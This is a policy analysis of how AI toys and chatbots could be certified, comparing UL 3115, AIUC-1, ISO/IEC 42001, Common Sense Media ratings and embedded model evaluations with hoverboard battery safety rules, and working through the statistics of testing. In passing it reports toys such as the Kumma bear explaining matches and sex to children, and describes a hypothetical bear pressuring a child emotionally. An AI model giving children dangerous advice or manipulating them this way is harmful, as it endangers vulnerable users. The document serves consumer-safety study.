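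A second standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including their competence and impartiality. That should discourage careless auditing, but shoppers could still misread the certificate, as users did when they took TRUSTe's privacy seal as a general sign of an honest website.

IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* is a separate programme that certifies AI systems against ethical criteria.

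### Ratings for parents

Common Sense Media buys AI toys and talks to them, which no certifier is known to have done. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers set up accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, asked three toys prepared questions and also played with them freely. They judged the toys' answers, voice recognition, privacy practices and features that encourage a child to become attached. The overall rating was "Unacceptable".

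In a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported an inappropriate remark, and a third were unsure. The organisation had judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable, and concluded that the real rate was much higher than parents reported. Parents probably miss many such remarks, but the two figures are not comparable, because the 4% is a share of families and the 27% is a share of outputs.

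Common Sense Media opened a Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026, modelled on crash-test ratings for cars. It says the institute will set standards, publish ratings and release tests that developers can run on their own models (Common Sense Media, 2026). Published tests are useful to careful developers, but others could train their products to pass those particular questions, so the institute will need to keep some questions secret.

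The institute has a $20 million annual budget, according to a CNN story that KRDO carried. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence, and it bars funders' current employees from the advisory board. Companies pay into a general budget and cannot choose a lenient assessor, so the arrangement is a little like the common fund for auditors in Gujarat. Still, the institute will be rating products built on its funders' models, and losing a large donor would hurt it.

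After observing young children with a talking AI toy, University of Cambridge researchers recommended new safety kitemarks, the British term for safety labels, which parents could see in the shop (*Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*).

### Outside evaluators at the model providers

The largest model providers have begun to let outsiders examine their models more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

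OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce is also a partner of the Youth AI Safety Institute, so it may study both a model and the children's products that use it.

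The American government is pushing for more outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. If each company also picks and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat.

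These evaluations examine the model in much more depth than UL 3115 or AIUC-1 does, and a weakness they find could matter to every application that uses the model. But an evaluator at OpenAI does not see the instructions a toy maker adds or the database where the toy maker keeps children's conversations. Similarly, inspecting a battery cell factory is worthwhile but cannot show whether a hoverboard has the right charger.

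### An AI teddy bear in each scheme

Suppose a small company sells a bear for children aged three to six that runs on a large provider's model. It has three faults:

- **Dangerous advice.** After about twenty minutes of conversation, the bear explains how to light a match.
- **Exposed transcripts.** Strangers can read children's conversations through a web portal. Bondu, the maker of one of the toys that Common Sense Media tested, exposed more than 50,000 transcripts this way, according to TechRepublic's *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up*.
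- **Emotional pressure.** The bear tells a child who wants to stop playing that it will be lonely. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) warned that young children may come to trust such a "friend" as they trust the adults who care for them.

No toy is known to have gone through all these schemes, so the entries below are estimates based on their published methods.

| Scheme | Dangerous advice | Exposed transcripts | Emotional pressure |
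|---|---|---|---|
| UL 3115 | Only if the maker's own tests include long conversations | Possibly, if the security documents reveal it | Unlikely |
| AIUC-1 | Probably, if testers imitate a child and keep talking | Probably | Unlikely |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, but an auditor may notice that nobody tests for it | No, but an auditor may notice that nobody checks access | No |
| Common Sense Media rating | Probably | Unlikely | Yes |
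| Outside evaluation of the model | Possibly, as a general weakness in long conversations | No | Unlikely |

UL's assessors would start from the bear's intended use. A maker that honestly describes its product as a toy for three-year-olds should have to show how it keeps dangerous subjects out of the conversation. But if its evidence consists of short exchanges, everything in the file could be accurate and still not include the match instructions. A maker could also declare the bear suitable for ages 16 and over, as some Amazon sellers do, and an assessor would have to challenge that claim before asking the right questions.

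AIUC-1's testers are the most likely to find the instructions about matches before the bear goes on sale, because they look for harmful advice. They would have to adapt their methods, since a child talks differently from an angry customer. The scheme also audits privacy and security, so it has a good chance of catching the open portal. Emotional pressure is harder to catch, because a reply that sounds affectionate would not obviously count as offensive or high-risk.

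An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would not need to talk to the bear. The auditor could still find that no one at the company is responsible for safety, which would help explain the other faults.

Common Sense Media's researchers would notice the emotional pressure because they look for it. They would probably find the match instructions if they played for long enough. They would be less likely to spot the open portal, because they review privacy policies and data practices but do not normally try to break into a company's systems. Their rating would come after some families had already bought the bear.

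The bear's battery would need separate testing, since UL 3115 supplements ordinary product standards and does not replace them.

### How many clean conversations are enough?

A short test is often enough to expose a bad toy, but showing that a toy rarely fails takes far more testing. If 27% of a toy's answers to a set of questions are unsuitable, the chance that ten answers in a row are all suitable is 0.73^10, or about 4%.

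Let p be the chance that a conversation goes wrong, and suppose that testers run n independent conversations. The probability that none of them goes wrong is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking which value of p would make a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

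p ≈ 3/n

Testers need about 30,000 conversations with no failures to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Conversations with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows, at a million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
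| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A million conversations a day is plausible. Robopoet sold roughly 100,000 plush toys in 2025, and they would reach that total if each had ten conversations a day. The true number of failures could be much lower than 100, or even zero, but 30,000 conversations without a failure are too few to show that. If one conversation fails during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and testers would need about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim.

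ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests are an example of current practice. If its agents passed every one, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about one in 1,900 tests. If the tests were spread evenly over 14 categories, each category would have about 417 tests, and the bound for each would rise to one in 139. The tests were deliberately hostile, however, so ordinary callers would probably cause fewer failures.

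Hostile tests can therefore save a lot of effort. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 turns to a dangerous subject and that the toy fails only in those. After 3,000 clean tests of dangerous conversations, the bound on failures within that group is one in 1,000. Across all conversations it is one in a million, or at most one failure a day instead of 100. But it is hard to know which conversations are dangerous. The Miko 3 robot started talking about a shooting game after mishearing its name in "Hey Miko", a phrase that a tester concentrating on knives and drugs would not have thought to try.

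At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations would also take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. In practice, a second AI model would have to play the child, and software would have to judge the replies. That software will miss some failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n and testers need 60,000 clean conversations. The formula also assumes independent trials, so asking 100 questions 300 times each would reveal much less than holding 30,000 different conversations.

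Hoverboard laboratories can work with a few samples because they can test beyond normal use. A board that survives twice the weight of its heaviest permitted rider will also bear a lighter one. Conversations have no comparable scale, so a chatbot that refuses a direct question about matches may still answer when a child asks it as part of a story about a birthday cake.

### When a test result goes out of date

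The 30,000 conversations test one combination of model, instructions, filters and settings. If the provider updates the model, the chance of a failure may change, and the old bound no longer applies. The chance of a failure could fall, as it apparently did when FoloToy moved its Kumma bear to a different chatbot, but tests of the earlier version could not have shown this.

A new prompt can have the same effect. Suppose parents complain that the bear is dull, and the maker adds a line telling the model to answer every question with enthusiasm. The model has not changed and the toy looks the same in the shop, but the bear may now be less likely to refuse a question about matches. The maker can send that line to every bear in an afternoon, while a hoverboard factory that wanted to change its cells would have to buy new ones.

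Even if the maker changes nothing, a toy may end up with different users. Tests based on eight-year-olds' conversations are less informative once thousands of four-year-olds are using the toy.

The schemes handle changes to AI models differently. A UL 3115 certificate covers a specific version but can last three years, during which a model that changed every month would go through 36 versions. AIUC-1 has quarterly tests, so the latest results should be no more than about three months old. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that each assurance decision apply to one use of AI and that firms refresh it when appropriate.

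A maker can reduce the problem by staying on a fixed version of the model, where the provider allows it, and repeating the tests before switching. Repeating the full 30,000 conversations every quarter would take 120,000 a year, which is feasible for software but not for human testers. After a small change, a shorter test might catch an obvious new fault, though it would not restore the one-in-10,000 bound. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could help, because auditors can check whether the company has a rule that the tests must be rerun before any new model or prompt is released.

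## Do AI applications need certification like hoverboards?

AI toys and chat apps resemble hoverboards in how companies make and sell them, but they are harder to test and easier to change or switch off. The case for certification is strongest for products with a narrow use and vulnerable users, such as talking toys for small children. People who accept the comparison still propose different remedies, from government approval before sale to lawsuits afterwards, and some think certification would do more harm than good.

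### Where the comparison holds

In both booms, many brands depended on the same kind of part, near-identical batteries for hoverboards and OpenAI's models for AI applications. Starting up is even cheaper with AI. A hoverboard firm had to pay for parts and labour for every board, while the consumer group PIRG built the software for a mock teddy bear in minutes.

Hoverboard sellers and AI toy makers can both go out of business and leave risks behind. Hoverboard LLC's customers still had the boards and their batteries after it closed. If an AI toy maker closes and stops paying for its model, the toy stops talking, which removes one danger, but the children's recordings and transcripts may stay on a server that nobody looks after.

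Buyers cannot judge a hoverboard or an AI toy in the shop. In a letter led by Fairplay and PIRG, 67 organisations and 42 individuals complained that toy companies tell buyers too little about which models they use, how they test the toys, what limits they set and what happens to children's data. Parents can talk to a toy before giving it to a child, which is more than they can do to check a sealed battery cell. But a few minutes with Kumma, the bear that discussed matches and sex, would have given them too good an impression, because its answers got worse as conversations went on.

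The person at risk is also often someone other than the buyer. A burning battery can kill the neighbours, and a small child does not choose the toy or understand its risks. In both cases, leaving safety to the buyer's judgement protects the buyer rather than the person at risk.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Everyone agrees that a burning battery is a failure. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) make the same point about steam boilers. The Franklin Institute, a private body, could write boiler standards in 1836 without much need for democratic oversight, because nobody wanted boilers to explode. Hadfield and Clark argue that bias in AI is different, because engineers who write a standard for it are settling a dispute about values. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which would be subject to the rules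 they discuss.

AI toys raise both kinds of question. Nearly everyone agrees that a toy bear shouldn't teach a three-year-old to strike a match. But people disagree about whether a toy robot may tell a child that it will be sad when the child leaves, or whether small children should have such toys at all. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that children need human relationships and offline play, and that AI toys must not displace them. Laboratory tests can't answer that objection, because it applies even to a toy that works perfectly.

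Both kinds of product can change after a laboratory has tested them, as Apex's battery cells apparently did. But an update can change a chatbot in every home overnight, so its certificate can go out of date very quickly. Updates also let a maker repair toys it has already sold. FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, advertises PIRG's later finding that the updated bear was "better behaved".

Customs officers stopped tens of thousands of hoverboards in Britain and the United States. They can also stop an AI toy that has an illegal plug or lacks a certificate, but they cannot check what its chatbot will tell a child next month. Phone apps don't pass through ports, so app stores are the closest equivalent to customs.

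The last difference is the power to switch a product off. Apex could have stopped delivering cells, but it could not have disabled the cells already in people's bags. A model provider can disable products already sold, because every answer comes from its computers. OpenAI did this to FoloToy, but the effect did not last long. Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught Telling Kids* that FoloToy resumed sales after a week-long internal review. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) found the bear on FoloToy's website on November 27, about ten days after the suspension, at the same $99 price and running on a new chatbot.

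### Required certification for toys, companions and health apps

Supporters of required certification want makers to show that a product is safe before selling it. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's ban on toys with companion chatbots, called for a halt to AI toys "until they are proven safe for kids". J. Paul Wright of Alliance 4 Children, a British group, told Giella that AI toys need independent proof of safety before children play with them.

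The state bans are temporary and do not create certification schemes. On November 24, 2026, New York's governor signed a ban like California's. New York's ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and lasts five years from February 22, 2027.

The argument for checks before sale is that neither parents nor injury records are likely to reveal a toy's dangerous advice afterwards. If harm is rarely discovered once a toy is sold, its maker should first have to provide evidence that it is safe.

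Supporters also point to related products. In its analysis of the California bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts the death of Megan Garcia's son, who used Character.AI, and warns that the same technology is now going into toys. This is a good reason for caution, but a teenager's attachment to a character on an app is only indirect evidence about a small child playing with a toy bear.

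Healthcare already has an approval system that covers AI. By May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. A device that looks for one disease in a scan is fairly easy to check, because reviewers can compare its results with confirmed diagnoses. A health chatbot that answers any question is much harder to check, and a toy that makes up stories has no correct answers to check against.

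The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the California ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026). It told legislators that a toy with filters and parental controls would be just as illegal as one without them, so makers would have no reason to compete on safety. It also predicted that lawmakers would be "no closer to a framework" when the ban ended. This is a strong objection to a ban, but not to certification. The foundation praised California's existing toy rules for identifying specific hazards and setting standards for them.

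E-cigarettes are a more serious warning for supporters of approval, because most of those sold are still unauthorised. AI toys would probably be easier to control, because a few large websites sell many of them and families buy them less often. Companion apps are more like e-cigarettes, because their users come back every day and some would probably keep using a banned app through its website.

China's power bank certificates are more encouraging, because they let regulators act quickly against the manufacturer Romoss, though some makers borrowed or misused them. A toy maker could cheat more easily, by submitting an AI teddy bear with strict instructions for its model and loosening them after the bear passed. To catch this, an inspector would have to buy the bear in a shop and talk to it.

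### Voluntary standards and licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators struggle to turn a goal such as non-discrimination into technical requirements, and that the standards bodies that can do so are not accountable to voters.

Their alternative is a "regulatory market". The government decides on an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it by their own methods. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. To keep them from competing on leniency, the government audits the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that misses the target.

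For AI toys, the target might be no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations with children under eight. One private regulator might use software that imitates a child to test every new version of a toy. Another might scan real transcripts for warning signs.

Regulatory markets are risky because companies choose who regulates them. Factories in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors, who passed most of the plants that broke the limit, even though the state could strike off dishonest auditors. As a safeguard, Hadfield and Clark would have the government measure the outcome itself. That is feasible for self-driving cars, because crashes leave records. Nobody keeps a comparable record of dangerous answers from AI toys, so the government would have to create one or run its own tests. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work everywhere.

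Several American states are trying a weaker, voluntary version. Fathom, an advocacy group, promotes laws under which a state sets safety goals and authorises independent verification organisations to check AI products against them. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the group's intended bargain, in which a company would meet a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety in return for some protection from liability.

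An early version of California's SB 813 included such protection. If a certified AI product injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The legislature's summary of the final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include this presumption.

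California's new framework for assessing AI safety risks is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The state has until January 1, 2028, to carry out the steps for selecting and regulating verifiers. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Connecticut's legislature has also passed verification provisions, Fathom reports. Virginia has enacted a measure on verification organisations that involves its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

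Companies have less reason to volunteer for certification without the presumption, but the presumption could have been unfair to people hurt by a certified product. The Jetson hoverboard that two parents blamed for their daughters' deaths carried a UL label. Under a rule like the early version of SB 813, parents in that position who accused the maker of carelessness would first have had to overcome the presumption created by the certificate.

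Because verification brings no legal reward, the pressure to get it has to come from gatekeepers. The hoverboard standard was voluntary too, but large retailers enforced it. In the CPSC's 2023 shop survey, most of the hoverboards and similar products carried a laboratory's mark, but few of the e-bikes did, and the e-bike market has many small importers.

Amazon's new rule that brands need its approval to sell AI toys could have a similar effect. Franz told Giella that it was unclear how Amazon would approve brands, and asked Amazon to make the process public. Amazon still sold AI companions for adults. A shop can also relax its rules at any time, for example once news coverage stops.

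### Duties for model providers

A regulator could supervise a few model providers more easily than thousands of app makers. *Certified Safe* argues that governments should seriously consider pre-market approval for frontier models, but it recommends several preparatory steps first.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites. They thought FDA-style approval fitted frontier AI poorly in several respects, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows all the harms to look for, and many parties contribute to the final result. An AI teddy bear has the same problems on a smaller scale, since its behaviour depends on the model, the toy maker's instructions and the child.

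The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, because only the attachment is malicious and the model has no access to it. To be sure of refusing every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, a model cannot tell that a question about knives comes from a three-year-old unless the toy maker supplies that information.

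Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about deliberate misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents. Most known toy failures are closer to accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for material that is harmful no matter who asks for it, such as child sexual abuse images. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The weakness that ChatGPT and Kumma shared in long conversations supports this view, because a better model could have helped both.

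Hoverboards are good evidence against relying on certified components, because a board made of safe parts can still be dangerous. Similarly, a toy maker could learn something useful about its supplier from an AI model's certificate, but the certificate wouldn't show that the finished toy was safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate proposal that is more promising for toys. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting customers' misuse. They argue that investigators can judge an account from hundreds of requests more easily than a model can judge each request as it arrives.

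A toy maker's account should be especially easy to recognise, because the maker's instructions usually reach the provider with every question. If the maker tells the model to act as a child's teddy bear, the provider could ask for test results or require stricter filters before the toy goes on sale. Futurism reported that only one of the five providers PIRG tried, Anthropic, asked about the planned product.

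Providers would have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the accounts they would be checking. If the duty applied only to American providers, a careless maker could also switch to a foreign provider, as FoloToy did, or run an open model itself.

Suspensions by providers could also be unfair to app makers. The CPSC must offer a hearing before it orders a recall, while a provider can suspend a customer under its contract. Some providers sell chat apps that compete with their customers' products, so they could use safety as an excuse to remove a rival. Published rules and a right of appeal would reduce that risk but slow suspensions.

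### Liability, incident reports and recalls

Another approach is to let companies sell without a certificate, then make them report harm, repair the product and pay the people they hurt. American law already treats most consumer products roughly this way. The main advantage for AI is that nobody has to predict every failure. A company that could lose a lawsuit over any kind of harm has a reason to look for faults that no standard covers.

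Companies may find it hard to claim that they couldn't foresee harmful output. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* warns that generative AI is already known to drift into harmful content, and predicts that regulators will compare promises such as "age-appropriate" with what the product does.

Software is also easier to repair than a battery, but lawsuits and recalls depend on somebody noticing the harm. The best-known chatbot lawsuits followed deaths, after which families looked for a cause. A toy that gave a thousand children mildly harmful advice would probably never lead to a lawsuit. Even when someone does sue, the seller may have disappeared, as the seller of the Fox family's hoverboard did. Blame is also hard to divide. AI as Normal Technology calls responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and says nobody yet has a good understanding of how to allocate it.

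Nearly all toy recalls are also voluntary, according to NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), so the number of recalls partly reflects how willing companies are to act. ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* notes that shoppers could still buy recalled toys, although selling them is illegal. The CPSC does not intend to pursue toys over psychological harm, so a recall for that reason would depend on the maker.

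Incident reporting could work better for chatbots than it did for hoverboards, because the company often holds the transcripts. But a duty to report faults does little if the company never looks for them, so the law would also have to require regular searches of the transcripts. With AI toys, these are children's private conversations, and many people who worry about the toys also object to companies recording children. R.J. Cross of PIRG warned in an interview with Giella that parents do not know where the recordings go or who uses them. A company could search the transcripts automatically and delete most of them soon afterwards, but it would still have to record the conversations.

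For the physical products, acting only after harm does not seem to have been fast. Hoverboard recalls took nine months or more, while Romoss acted within weeks in a country that already required certificates. One case is weak evidence, but a company has a strong reason to cooperate if a regulator can suspend its certificates.

### The case against certification

Sceptics argue that certification protects established companies and reassures buyers without good reason. Hadfield and Clark want outside regulation, but they provide some support for the first complaint. Large corporations can pay employees to work full-time on standards committees, while small firms and public interest groups usually cannot. Hadfield and Clark also had to pay about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that the International Organization for Standardization had published by summer 2022, and the licence barred them from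 sharing the texts. That is a small sum for a big toy company, but it puts off parents and campaigners who want to know what a certificate means.

FDA approval of e-cigarettes gave a large advantage to companies that could pay for expensive studies. Chatbot tests could cost much less, especially if software holds most of the conversations. Certification could even help some small companies. A new toy maker has no reputation, so an independent certificate may be its best way to show that its bear is safer than competing toys. Miko, which did comparatively well in PIRG's 2026 tests, might have stayed on Amazon if it had held a certificate that the retailer trusted.

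False reassurance is harder to prevent. Miko told Giella in a statement that its robot was "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". COPPA is the federal law on children's online privacy, so compliance covers how a company handles data, not whether its chatbot gives a child dangerous advice. A hurried parent could easily miss the difference, as internet users did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

A commenter on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argued that a metal rod in a car is equally strong whether or not a standard for it exists, but that using it without one would be foolish. Similarly, a certificate does not by itself make a toy safer, but it gives the buyer a reason to trust the toy. That reason is weak if the tests did not resemble the way children play.

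Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to the comparison for advanced AI, arguing that many proposed rules ignore the realities of creating powerful AI safely. A check before sale, for instance, comes too late if a system is dangerous while its developer is still building it. This is a good reason not to rely on product certification for frontier models, but it matters much less for an AI teddy bear, which can harm a child only once a child has it.

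### Can anyone specify the harms in advance?

Required certification and regulatory markets both depend on the government being able to describe what it wants to prevent. Hadfield and Clark describe China's attempt to do this for chatbots, a standard for generative AI services that requires developers to have at least 500 test questions the model should refuse and another 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the acceptable ones. Without the second limit, a developer could pass with a chatbot that refused almost everything.

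A toy standard could use similar lists for matches, knives, pills and sex, and could check that a toy's camera stays off after a parent turns it off. Emotional dependence is harder to cover with a list, because a friendly sentence may be harmless once but harmful if a child hears it every evening.

UL could publish its hoverboard standard within months partly because the standard covers only electrical and fire hazards. The FDA's much broader public health test for e-cigarettes led to long reviews, though the large number of applications also contributed. A certificate for AI toys would probably be quicker to write and easier to enforce if it covered only a few dangers, but it would not satisfy people who worry mainly about children's attachment to the toys.

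### Do the tests predict what happens in use?

Toys could meet the Chinese limit and still give many dangerous answers. Suppose 100,000 toys each hold ten conversations a day, and one conversation in 1,000 includes a dangerous question. That makes 1,000 dangerous questions a day. If the toys refuse 95% of them, children still get 50 dangerous answers a day. A standard for small children would need a much stricter limit. It would also need to test long conversations, because a list of single questions could miss the kind of fault that PIRG found in Kumma.

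Laboratory tests for physical products miss some problems too, particularly defects in battery cells. The FDA did not rely entirely on tests before sale even for Glas's age-locked e-cigarette, and required the company to keep tracking the lock in real use.

The less reliable tests before sale are, the stronger the case for checks after sale by a model provider, a private verifier or a regulator. Tests before sale are still useful. A few hours of conversation would have exposed most of the faults that PIRG found, so a required test would have found them before families bought the toys.

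### Who can act fastest?

The table compares how quickly different organisations responded. The starting points differ, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Who acted | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cut off the maker of the Kumma bear | About a week after PIRG's report |
| Amazon | Removed AI toys from at least eight brands | Nine days or less after the campaigners' letter, but about a year after Alilo's bunny first failed PIRG's tests |
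| Amazon | Stopped selling hoverboards | About two months after the London fires |
| CPSC | Told hoverboard sellers to comply with UL 2272 | About four months after the London fires |
| California | Passed a ban on AI toys | About ten months after PIRG's report on Kumma; the ban starts in January 2027 |
| Federal appeals court | Let part of the Fox family's case against Amazon continue | About three years after the fire |

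Private companies acted fastest, but their decisions were the crudest or the easiest to get around. Amazon removed Miko's toys along with worse ones, and FoloToy switched chatbots. California's ban took much longer, but a toy maker cannot escape it by changing model providers. Model providers' speed is the best argument for giving them a duty to act, but the best argument for a law is the need to bind every seller.

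OpenAI and Amazon also acted only after campaigners had found the faults. PIRG publishes its main toy report once a year, in November, so a fault in a bear that goes on sale in January could go unnoticed for ten months.
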